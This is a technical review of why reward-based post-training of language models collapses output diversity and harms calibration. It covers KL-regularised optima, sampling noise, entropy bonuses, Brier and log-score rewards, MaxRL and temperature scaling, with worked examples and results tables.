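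The penalty already contains a diversity term. It expands to βH(q) + β Σ qᵢ ln πᵢ, which is an entropy bonus of strength β plus a term that favours answers that are likely under the reference model. By the formula for q*, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, but that probability can be tiny. In the bridge example, the less likely year keeps only 0.8% at β = 0.1, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.01, where nobody would see it in a sample. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that such terms prevent collapse, which is correct only in the sense that no probability falls to exactly zero.

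The formula also describes training without a penalty. Starting from the reference model, t of the idealised updates above produce exactly q* with β = 1/(tη). Stopping early is therefore equivalent to using a strong penalty, and training for longer to weakening it.

### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfect optimiser would produce under the settings developers commonly use. Dividing q* for one answer by q* for another cancels Z and leaves

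q₁*/q₂* = (π₁/π₂) exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, even if the penalty is weakened by lowering β. This is usual for mathematics problems with several valid solutions, each of which earns 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution 60% of the time, another 4% of the time and wrong solutions otherwise, successful training removes the wrong ones and leaves the two correct ones at about 94% and 6%.

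The exponential magnifies even slight differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. Reward models that score essays or conversations seldom give two good responses exactly the same score, so one of them ends up with nearly all the probability.

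When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the optimised model prefers. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The optimised model preferred the more familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the better-rewarded one at β = 0.10. Only one value of β makes both answers equally likely, and that value differs from pair to pair.

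A flexible model can match its target distribution under either direction of the KL penalty, so collapse depends on the target. Many researchers have instead attributed collapse to the direction. The standard penalty, KL(q‖π), is often said to concentrate on a few outcomes, and the reversed one, KL(π‖q), to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this view comes from fitting distributions too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is qᵢ = βπᵢ/(Λ − rᵢ), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model.

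*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues instead that, by focusing on the standard penalty, researchers have overlooked alternatives that could prevent collapse. Solving the bridge example with both penalties suggests that each side is partly right, because reversing the penalty can preserve useful variety without making the probabilities truthful. At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives a split of 94/6 instead of 99/1, which is still far from the honest 70/30. But it raises pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, from 74% to 89% on the bridge questions.

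GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same, which explains why training did not even out the two numbers. It can't explain why a run that began with some of each ended with only one, especially when that number was 2.

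### Noise that accumulates

A second cause is sampling error, which reduces diversity even when the reward favours no answer over another. Training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, and the errors in those estimates lower entropy on average. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a noisy step is equally likely to change the split to 80/20 or 60/40. The average split is still 70/30, but entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.50 if the split becomes 80/20 and rises only to 0.67 if it becomes 60/40, so the average entropy drops to 0.59.

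Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, call this variance accumulation. They first prove that an ideal update with a right-or-wrong reward leaves the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged, as in the equal-reward result above. They then study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all of which earn a reward of 1. The expected update is zero because the model already fits its own output, but expected entropy still falls, as in the 70/30 example.

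Over many steps the split between the two answers drifts, and a run that gets close to 100/0 seldom samples the other answer, so it has little chance to drift back. If the average split across runs stayed at 70/30, about 70% of runs would end up giving only the first answer and about 30% only the second. This drift could explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment settled on a single number.

The theorem requires nonzero sampling noise and a model that keeps training on its own changing output, since a fixed teacher would pull the model back after a chance movement. Entropy must also be concave over the range of parameter values that each update crosses, meaning that its graph curves downwards there. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but training changes the network's parameters, and entropy may not be concave in those. For example, if a single parameter sets the log odds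 between two answers, entropy is concave only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, the theorem does not guarantee a further fall in entropy.

The more familiar explanation for collapse is that training reinforces whatever the model already says most often. To separate the effect of noise from this, Huang, Yan and colleagues reversed the reward and gave every sample −1. Common responses then received the most penalties, which should raise entropy. The theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average because of rare but large drops, which they observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting an average reward from each sample's reward, a standard way to reduce noise, consistently slowed the loss of entropy while the final training reward stayed about the same. These results indicate that noise contributes to collapse in practice, but they don't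 establish how much.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The best-known early evidence of its effect on calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but the post-trained model was much less so. The plots cover only the token probabilities of one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

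Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models and separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They gave each model questions from MMLU and read the probability it gave each of the four answer letters. They tested the post-trained versions twice, once with the plain prompt used for the pretrained versions and once with the question and answer in a chat format.

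| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
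| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated after post-training. On average, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain prompt and to 0.22 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from post-training itself rather than the change of format. Calibration also worsened when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state, as a percentage, how likely each of the four options was to be correct. The average ECE for these stated probabilities was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after it in the chat format, which casts doubt on Wagner and Abend's recommendation to obtain probabilities by asking for them.

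Nakkiran and colleagues tested how well calibrated models' answer distributions were on open questions, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Among pretrained models that answered directly, calibration did not depend on size or accuracy. The researchers' theory predicts calibration after pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, but not after reward-based training.

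They checked this prediction on three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first had only been pretrained, and the second had also been fine-tuned on instructions. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and aims at the same KL-regularised optimum without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Comparing versions of the same model gives more direct evidence that the change of objective is responsible than comparing only pretrained and finished models, but this test covers a single lineage.

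### Which stage loses the diversity

Fine-tuning looks different when diversity is measured. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

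The checkpoints come from three training routes that start with the same pretrained model. The reasoning route fine-tunes it on worked solutions from two teacher models, then applies DPO and reinforcement learning. The direct-answer route takes the fine-tuned reasoning model, retrains it on responses from a wider range of sources, then applies the same two stages. The third route applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The table shows the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

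| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning, the one stage with a strictly proper objective, removed the most diversity. If the training data comes from two teachers with similar habits, a model that copies it accurately will have a narrow range of outputs. Retraining on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the first round of fine-tuning. Making the reasoning models answer without their reasoning recovered almost none of it and lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, so the narrowing was in the model's learned distribution, not in the format of its responses.

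The 93% of diversity retained under reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence against the theory of collapse, because the training had not changed those models much. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. Karouzos and colleagues also note that this training used no KL penalty, which leaves its limited length as the main restraint. The 93% is also an average that includes many tasks the reward did not target. Reinforcement learning removed a good deal of diversity where it had a clear target and diversity left to remove. On the same school mathematics problems, for example, the final stage of the direct-answer route removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity.

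This loss limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Voting, which means taking the most common of 16 answers, raised the pretrained model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems by 24 percentage points but raised the finished reasoning model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Much of that difference is harmless, since a model that is right 93% of the time has little left to gain. But Karouzos and colleagues also found that, among models of similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. Voting made every model less accurate on questions built around popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

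### When lost diversity and lost calibration come apart

Some loss of diversity is simply the removal of mistakes. Huang, Yan and colleagues split a model's entropy on a problem into three parts. If a proportion ρ of its responses is correct,

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻,

where H⁺ is the entropy among correct responses, H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ), the entropy of being right or wrong, is never more than 0.69. In their experiments H⁻ was usually several times H⁺, since there are more ways to go wrong. Suppose H⁺ is 20 and H⁻ is 60. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers total entropy from about 41 to 28, even if the correct responses remain exactly as varied as before. A calibrated model should become more concentrated when it learns more, so a fall in entropy is not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

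How much of the diversity loss remains among correct responses depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all responses and among correct ones only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct responses. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, so most of the narrowing on those two tasks affected responses that were already acceptable.

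Narrow fine-tuning can also reduce variety without making answers less honest. A model fine-tuned on one teacher's explanations of long division will explain it in fewer ways, but its probabilities for the final number can stay accurate. The Mistral comparison is consistent with this, since the fine-tuned version remained fairly well calibrated. But fine-tuning made models overconfident in Huang, Lu and Zeng's multiple-choice tests, so calibration doesn't always survive. Calibration in this sense doesn't apply to stories, where the only concern is losing variety.

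Concentrating probability on the most common answer can improve calibration when the reference model spreads its answers too widely. When Nakkiran and colleagues let pretrained models reason step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. These models were underconfident, and giving the most common answer more often would have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The calculation that turned 70/30 into 99/1, by contrast, began from a calibrated reference model.

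Calibration can also suffer while the variety of answers stays the same. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident-sounding responses higher whether or not they are correct, which can teach a model to express more confidence without changing its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias when they showed post-trained models the same answer twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

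## Which diversity terms make reward-based training honest, and at what strength?

An ordinary reward pushes a model towards its most likely answer, and a diversity term pushes it towards an even spread across answers. The model ends up honest only if the two balance at the true probabilities on every question, without anyone knowing those probabilities in advance. An entropy bonus achieves this when the reward is the logarithm of a probability and the bonus has a strength of exactly 1. When the reward is accuracy, no entropy bonus of fixed strength works, but a penalty on repeated answers does.

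### Entropy bonuses of different strengths

Suppose each answer earns ln pᵢ, the logarithm of its true probability, and the developer adds an entropy bonus of strength α. The model then maximises

Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ + αH(q).

Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ equal to a Lagrange multiplier λ gives ln pᵢ − α(ln qᵢ + 1) = λ, so the best qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/α). At α = 1 the best q is p, because the objective equals −KL(q‖p), which reaches its maximum of zero only when q = p. The best q is sharper than p when the bonus is weaker (α < 1) and flatter when it is stronger (α > 1).

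The table shows how often the model gives the likelier of two answers when the true split is 80/20. The last column replaces ln pᵢ with pᵢ, the expected reward when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The optimal probability of answer i is then proportional to exp(pᵢ/α).

| Entropy bonus α | Reward ln p | Reward p (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 77% |
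| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |

With an accuracy reward, an entropy bonus of about 0.43 makes the model give 80% probability to an answer whose true probability is 80%. But a 90/10 split needs a bonus of 0.36 and a 99/1 split needs 0.21, so a developer would have to know the true probabilities to choose the bonus. With three answers, there may be no right bonus even for a single question. If their true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the model needs a bonus of 0.43 to get the ratio of the first two right, but 0.18 to get the ratio of the last two right.

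### The preference matching theorem

Developers can't reward a model with ln p for a factual answer, because nobody knows p. Preference training comes closer to this reward because reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the odds that a rater prefers one response to another are e^(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards. Developers fit these rewards with the log score, so if 80% of raters prefer the first response, its fitted reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to many responses by setting pᵢ = e^rᵢ / Σ e^rⱼ, where pᵢ is the share of raters who would choose response i over all the others. Each reward is then ln pᵢ plus a constant that doesn't affect the optimum.

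Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, asked what a developer must add to such a reward to make the model reproduce p, a property they call preference matching. They allowed any smooth function R of a response's own probability, so the model maximises

Σ qᵢ[rᵢ + R(qᵢ)].

At the optimum, rᵢ + R(qᵢ) + qᵢR′(qᵢ) has the same value for every response. If the model matches the preferences, rᵢ is also ln qᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(q) + qR′(q) = −ln q + constant, which must hold at every probability q. Differentiating removes the constant and leaves

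qR″(q) + 2R′(q) + 1/q = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of qR(q), so integrating twice gives

R(q) = −ln q + C₁ + C₂/q.

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which distribution is best. Averaged over the model's responses, C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model does, and C₂/q adds C₂ for each possible response. The average of −ln q is the entropy, so an entropy bonus of strength 1 is the only regulariser of this kind that matches preferences. It is also sufficient, because it turns the objective into −KL(q‖p) plus a constant, which is highest when q = p. The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

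The strength required for honesty depends on the units of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward, the required strength doubles too, so "strength 1" applies only to rewards on the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry fit produces.

Xiao and colleagues extend the theorem to regularisers that vary between responses, such as the KL penalty. They conclude that the standard KL penalty does not match preferences. The one exception, which they treat separately, is a penalty of strength 1 with a reference model that gives every possible response the same probability. No useful language model does that, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. For the same reason, the plain entropy bonus made one of their models write unreadable text, so they tested a modified version. It reduced the KL divergence between a 7-billion-parameter model and its reward model's distribution from 2.23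 to 1.57, still well above the zero that perfect matching would give.

### Separating entropy from the reference model

The KL penalty gives the same strength, β, to an entropy bonus and to a cross-entropy term, which favours responses with a high probability πᵢ under the reference model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave each term its own strength. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

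Σ qᵢrᵢ + αH(q) + β Σ qᵢ ln πᵢ.

With rewards from a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce fit, they show that the best qᵢ is proportional to

πᵢ^(β/α) pᵢ^(1/α).

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. Developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. This produces the 99.9999% in the table when the reference model favours neither answer. Raising α to 1 while leaving β unchanged removes the exponent on the preferences but keeps a small pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' experiments gave the best results with α between β and 1.

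They also give a version in the style of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a pair in which the rater preferred response 1 to response 2, its loss is

−ln σ(α ln(q₁/q₂) − β ln(π₁/π₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. The optimum is the same.

### Is it a proper scoring rule?

According to a corollary in the same paper, Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 is "a proper scoring rule, weighted by a reference policy prior", and the paper concludes that the method can produce well-calibrated models. But the optimum at α = 1 is proportional to πᵢ^β pᵢ, which equals p only if β is zero or the reference model gives the responses equal probability. Suppose the reference model gives one response 10% of the time and the alternative 90% of the time, but 80% of raters prefer the first. The trained model gives the preferred response 76% of the time at β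 = 0.1 and only 31% at β = 1.

Long responses can make the distortion large even when β is small, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens, and under the reference model each is on average e^0.2 times less likely than the tokens of an equally long alternative. The whole response is then e^20 times less likely. At β = 0.1, this cuts its odds by a factor of e², so a response that 80% of raters prefer has its share reduced to 35%.

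Even an honest reference model causes an error, because the objective then includes the same preferences twice, once through the model's probabilities and once through the reward. If π = p, the optimum at α = 1 is proportional to p^(1+β), so at β = 0.1 an 80% probability becomes 82%. The honest strength in that case is α = 1 + β.

Without the reference model, the objective has the right optimum, but its reinforcement-learning form still isn't a scoring rule. A scoring rule depends only on the reported distribution q and the outcome, so its expected value is an average of scores weighted by the true distribution p. No such average can equal −KL(q‖p), which depends on the logarithm of p. According to *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), a differentiable score is strictly proper exactly when the expected loss from misreporting is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function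 at the truth and its tangent drawn at the report. The log score's loss, KL(p‖q), has this form, but KL(q‖p), which puts the truth second, does not.

The log score is easier to use in practice because a developer can apply it to a single observed outcome, whereas the reward version needs an estimate of ln p for every response the model might give. Errors in that estimate directly distort the model's probabilities. If the reward model overstates the gap in ln p between two responses by 0.5, an 80% preference becomes 87%.

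The corollary holds exactly for the DPO version when α = 1 and β = 0. The loss then reduces to −ln[q₁/(q₁ + q₂)], the log loss for predicting which response the rater chose. But this loss omits the reference-model term, which keeps the text close to fluent writing.

Every version trains the model to match raters' preferences rather than the truth, so a perfectly matched model repeats a misconception as often as raters favour it. Matching also reproduces careless mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If each rater has an 80% chance of recognising the right answer to a sum, the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be right, but a matched model will give the wrong answer 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore call for matching only on prompts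 that have no single correct answer.

### Penalising agreement between samples

For questions that do have a correct answer, the Brier score offers a way to repair an accuracy reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, writes its expected value as

2Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ qᵢ² − 1.

The sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is the expected accuracy of a sampled answer. As *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out, Σ qᵢ² is the probability that two independent samples agree. Apart from a constant, the Brier score is therefore twice the accuracy minus the probability of agreement. Penalizing agreement promotes diversity, and at this weight the penalty makes an accuracy reward strictly proper. With a true 80/20 split, a model that samples honestly has an accuracy of 0.68 and an agreement probability of 0.68, so it scores 2(0.68) − 0.68 = 0.68. A model that always gives the likelier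 answer has an accuracy of 0.80 and an agreement probability of 1, so it scores 2(0.80) − 1 = 0.60.

Changing the weight moves the optimum. If the developer multiplies the agreement penalty by w and there are m possible answers, the best report is

qᵢ = 1/m + (pᵢ − 1/m)/w,

as long as none of these values is negative. Doubling the penalty halves each answer's distance from an even split, so 80/20 becomes 65/35. This is the same distortion as label smoothing with ε = 0.5. Too weak a penalty exaggerates the differences instead. At w = 0.8, the likelier answer gets 87.5%, and at w = 0.6 or below it gets everything. An entropy bonus always leaves every answer some probability, but a weak agreement penalty can remove an answer completely.

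A more general theorem by Xiao and colleagues leads to the same penalty. They replace the exponential in the preference model with any increasing function g, so that pᵢ is proportional to g(rᵢ), and derive a different regulariser for each g. If pᵢ is proportional to rᵢ, the regulariser is −q/2. The objective is then Σ qᵢrᵢ − ½Σ qᵢ², half the Brier expression, and it recovers p when the rewards are probabilities that sum to 1. The right diversity term therefore depends on how the reward relates to the probability. It is entropy when the reward is the log of the probability, and the agreement penalty when the reward is the probability itself.

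Because the Brier expression is linear in p, a trainer can estimate it from a single observed outcome. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, do this for a 2-billion-parameter model that chooses from a fixed list of options. They draw 32 answers per question, double the share that match the outcome and subtract the share of pairs that agree. For example, if four draws give A, A, A and B and the outcome is A, three-quarters of the draws match and three of the six pairs agree, so the estimate is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The estimate is right on average with two or more draws.

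*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tests whether the form of the score matters or whether any smooth training signal would work. It replaces a Brier score with the linear score 2u − 1, where u is the probability given to the correct answer. This is the exact average of a reward that is 1 for a correct sample and −1 for a wrong one. It is just as smooth, but the paper notes that it still favours concentrating on one answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the Brier version also saturated, and the log score did better. A likely reason is that, in a network with softmax outputs, the Brier score's slope vanishes as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, while the log score's slope does not, so the log score corrects confident errors more strongly.

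### Subtracting the model's own probability

Reinforcement learning can also reach the Brier optimum one sample at a time. The reward for a sampled answer a is

cₐ − qₐ,

where cₐ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and qₐ is the probability that the model gave it. A correct answer given with 30% probability earns 0.7, and one given with 90% probability earns only 0.1. A wrong answer costs 0.3 or 0.9 in the same two cases.

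Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out why this works. A policy-gradient method, the standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, multiplies the reward of each sampled answer by the gradient of its log probability. The average update is

Σ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½∇Σ (qₐ − cₐ)²,

which is half the gradient of the Brier score as this section writes it, with higher values better.

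The calculation treats the reward as a fixed number, even though it contains the model's own probability, qₐ. If the code also differentiates through this qₐ, the objective becomes Σ qₐcₐ − Σ qₐ², which is accuracy minus agreement. The agreement penalty then has twice its proper weight relative to accuracy, so the optimum for an 80/20 split is 65/35. The reward formula is the same in both versions, so a one-line coding error can cause training to reward dishonest probabilities.

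This reward is most useful when the trainer can see only whether the chosen answer was right. Antunes and colleagues give the example of sending a court document to one department. If that department is wrong, the trainer doesn't learn which one was right. When the correct answer is known, they prefer to apply the scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise.

*SanSi* (2026) compared this kind of reward with supervised training in a model that chooses among listed options. The reward-based training samples G answers at a time, which multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G but does not change the optimum. In three runs with different random seeds, the reward gave expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in all runs. Three runs are too few to show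 that the reward beats supervised training, but they show that reinforcement learning does not have to damage calibration when its reward follows a proper score.

### Taking the logarithm of the success probability

A developer can also change how the objective combines results across questions. Suppose each question has one correct answer, which the model reaches with probability q. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of q over the questions. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026), maximises the average of ln q. The probability q is summed over every line of reasoning and every wording that ends in the correct answer, so ln q is the log score of the model's answer distribution.

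On the 1,000 bridge questions that the model cannot tell apart, the average logarithm of the accuracy is 0.7 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the model gives the earlier and later year. This average is highest at the honest split, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.3. The logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because the logarithm of the average accuracy, ln(0.7q₁ + 0.3q₂), is highest when the model always gives the earlier year.

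A trainer can't calculate q exactly, because too many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Tajwar and colleagues use the series

ln q = −Σ (1 − q)^k / k,

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since (1 − q)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, maximising ln q amounts to maximising pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. With N samples per question, MaxRL captures the first N terms by averaging the update over the successful samples alone. If 2 of 16 samples succeed, it divides their summed gradients by 2, where the ordinary method divides by 16. If none succeed, the question contributes nothing.

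Cutting the series short makes the score improper, but often only slightly. With two answers and 16 terms, the optimum is 80.5% when the true probability is 80%, and 93% when it is 90%. An answer gets no probability if the odds against it are 16 to 1 or worse. With only 4 terms, an 80/20 split becomes 100/0. *AlphaBet* describes a related problem with a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This score is improper because a forecaster can report zero for an outcome whose true probability is 0.0005, lose nothing, and gain by moving that probability to other outcomes.

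Tajwar and colleagues checked the equivalence on image classification, where they could also train on the exact log score. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched training on the exact log score, while ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress from a low starting accuracy. They then trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics using 16 samples per problem. In seven of eight comparisons, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the original model and one trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. These results show that the models kept more of their useful variety, but they don't measure calibration.

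All these methods weight a question's update by a function of q. The weight is 1 for expected accuracy and 1/q for the log score. If the weight is 1/q^a with a above zero, the optimum is proportional to p^(1/a), the same distortion that an entropy bonus of strength a produces when the reward is ln p. *RL2ML* (2026) studies objectives between expected accuracy and the log score, and by this calculation those with a below 1 remain overconfident. GRPO's weight is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is the same for two answers whose probabilities sum to 1. The weights therefore cancel out on the bridge questions, and the likelier year still gets all the probability.

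MaxRL trains a model to give honest probabilities for which answer is correct, but it does not spread probability among several correct answers. Huang and colleagues prove that maximising ln q is equivalent to fitting the model to its own correct responses in their existing proportions. Ideal updates under ordinary reinforcement learning also preserve these proportions.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

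Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes, does even out correct answers. It divides the reward for each answer by the model's probability of giving it and holds that probability fixed during differentiation. The average update is

Σ qᵢ(rᵢ/qᵢ)∇ln qᵢ = ∇Σ rᵢ ln qᵢ,

which is the gradient of a log score with the rewards as weights. The optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so if rᵢ is the chance that answer i is correct, the model is honest. Holding the probability fixed is even more important here than with the reward cₐ − qₐ. If the software differentiates through it, the objective is Σ qᵢ(rᵢ/qᵢ) = Σ rᵢ, a constant, and the model learns nothing.

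In practice, inverse probability scaling estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. If an answer appears 4 times in 16, the method multiplies each copy's reward by 4, so every distinct answer has the same total weight however often it appears. This plain update is identical to MaxRL's when only one answer is correct. The two methods differ when several answers are correct, because inverse probability scaling aims to make those answers equally likely. For example, two valid solutions that started at 60% and 4% would both move to 50%.

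When probabilities are proportional to rewards, they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 give an 80/20 split, but adding 1 to each gives 1.8 and 1.2, or 60/40. By contrast, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum under entropy bonuses or agreement penalties. Proportional probabilities also don't measure uncertainty when the rewards are quality scores. Two essays with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would get 60% and 40% of the probability.

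On an artificial grid with a known target distribution, the method had an error of 0.003 in two dimensions, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. It found all the high-reward regions, while GRPO settled on one. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 with GRPO to 0.00037. Both methods had an entropy bonus, and the paper says that collapse occurs regardless of such regularisation. That claim is too strong, because an entropy bonus changes the objective and its optimum, although a weak bonus can still produce a result that looks like collapse.

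### The strengths developers actually use

The entropy bonuses in common use are much too weak to make a model honest. Slocum and colleagues tested values of α from 0.1 to 1.1 and say that the bonuses in ordinary reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller. If one answer has a 51% chance of being correct and another has a 49% chance, the optimal policy under an accuracy reward and a bonus of 0.001 makes the first answer nearly 500 million (e^20) times as probable as the second.

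Developers use entropy bonuses to keep the model exploring, and they judge them mainly by accuracy. Even by that measure, the evidence is mixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, finds strong results both with and without the bonuses, and *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) says it is still debated whether they are necessary. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that they help little, and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses and the small number of good ones. It proposes measuring entropy over a reduced set of tokens.

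According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a large entropy bonus makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. Some developers therefore adjust the strength during training and apply the bonus only when the model's average entropy per token falls below a threshold. This can sustain exploration, but it doesn't target honest probabilities. The honest entropy over answers is 0.50 for an 80/20 question, 0.06 for a 99/1 question and zero for one the model can answer with certainty. A single threshold doesn't account for these differences, and a model can meet it by varying its wording while always giving the same answer.

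Even a fixed bonus varies in effective strength from question to question under GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the samples are correct and about 0.1 when 99% are. Dividing by it doubles the reward in the first case and multiplies it by about ten in the second, so the same bonus is about five times weaker relative to the original reward on the question the model nearly always gets right.

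## Does changing the temperature restore honest probabilities?

Changing the temperature T requires no further training, because the software only divides the network's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. Developers change T for two unrelated reasons: to get more varied samples, and to bring overconfident probabilities into line with observed frequencies. The training loss can also include a temperature, which may differ from the one developers later use for sampling.

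Changing the temperature can be useful when variety is the only goal. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that models solve different problems at different temperatures. Spreading the samples over several temperatures raised the scores of four small Qwen3 models on five reasoning benchmarks by an average of 7.3 points. That gain comes from having a good solution among the samples, so it doesn't depend on accurate probabilities.

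### The cost of heating a calibrated model

Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers 80% and 20%, which are odds of 4 to 1. T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the likelier answer falls to 67%. T = 0.5 squares them, and it rises to 94%. If p is the true distribution and p_T the result of changing its temperature, the expected loss in log score is

KL(p‖p_T) = (1/T − 1)H(p) + ln Σ pᵢ^(1/T).

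For the 80/20 split, this is 0.044 at T = 2 and 0.115 at T = 0.5. It is zero only at T = 1, unless all possible answers are equally likely, in which case temperature has no effect.

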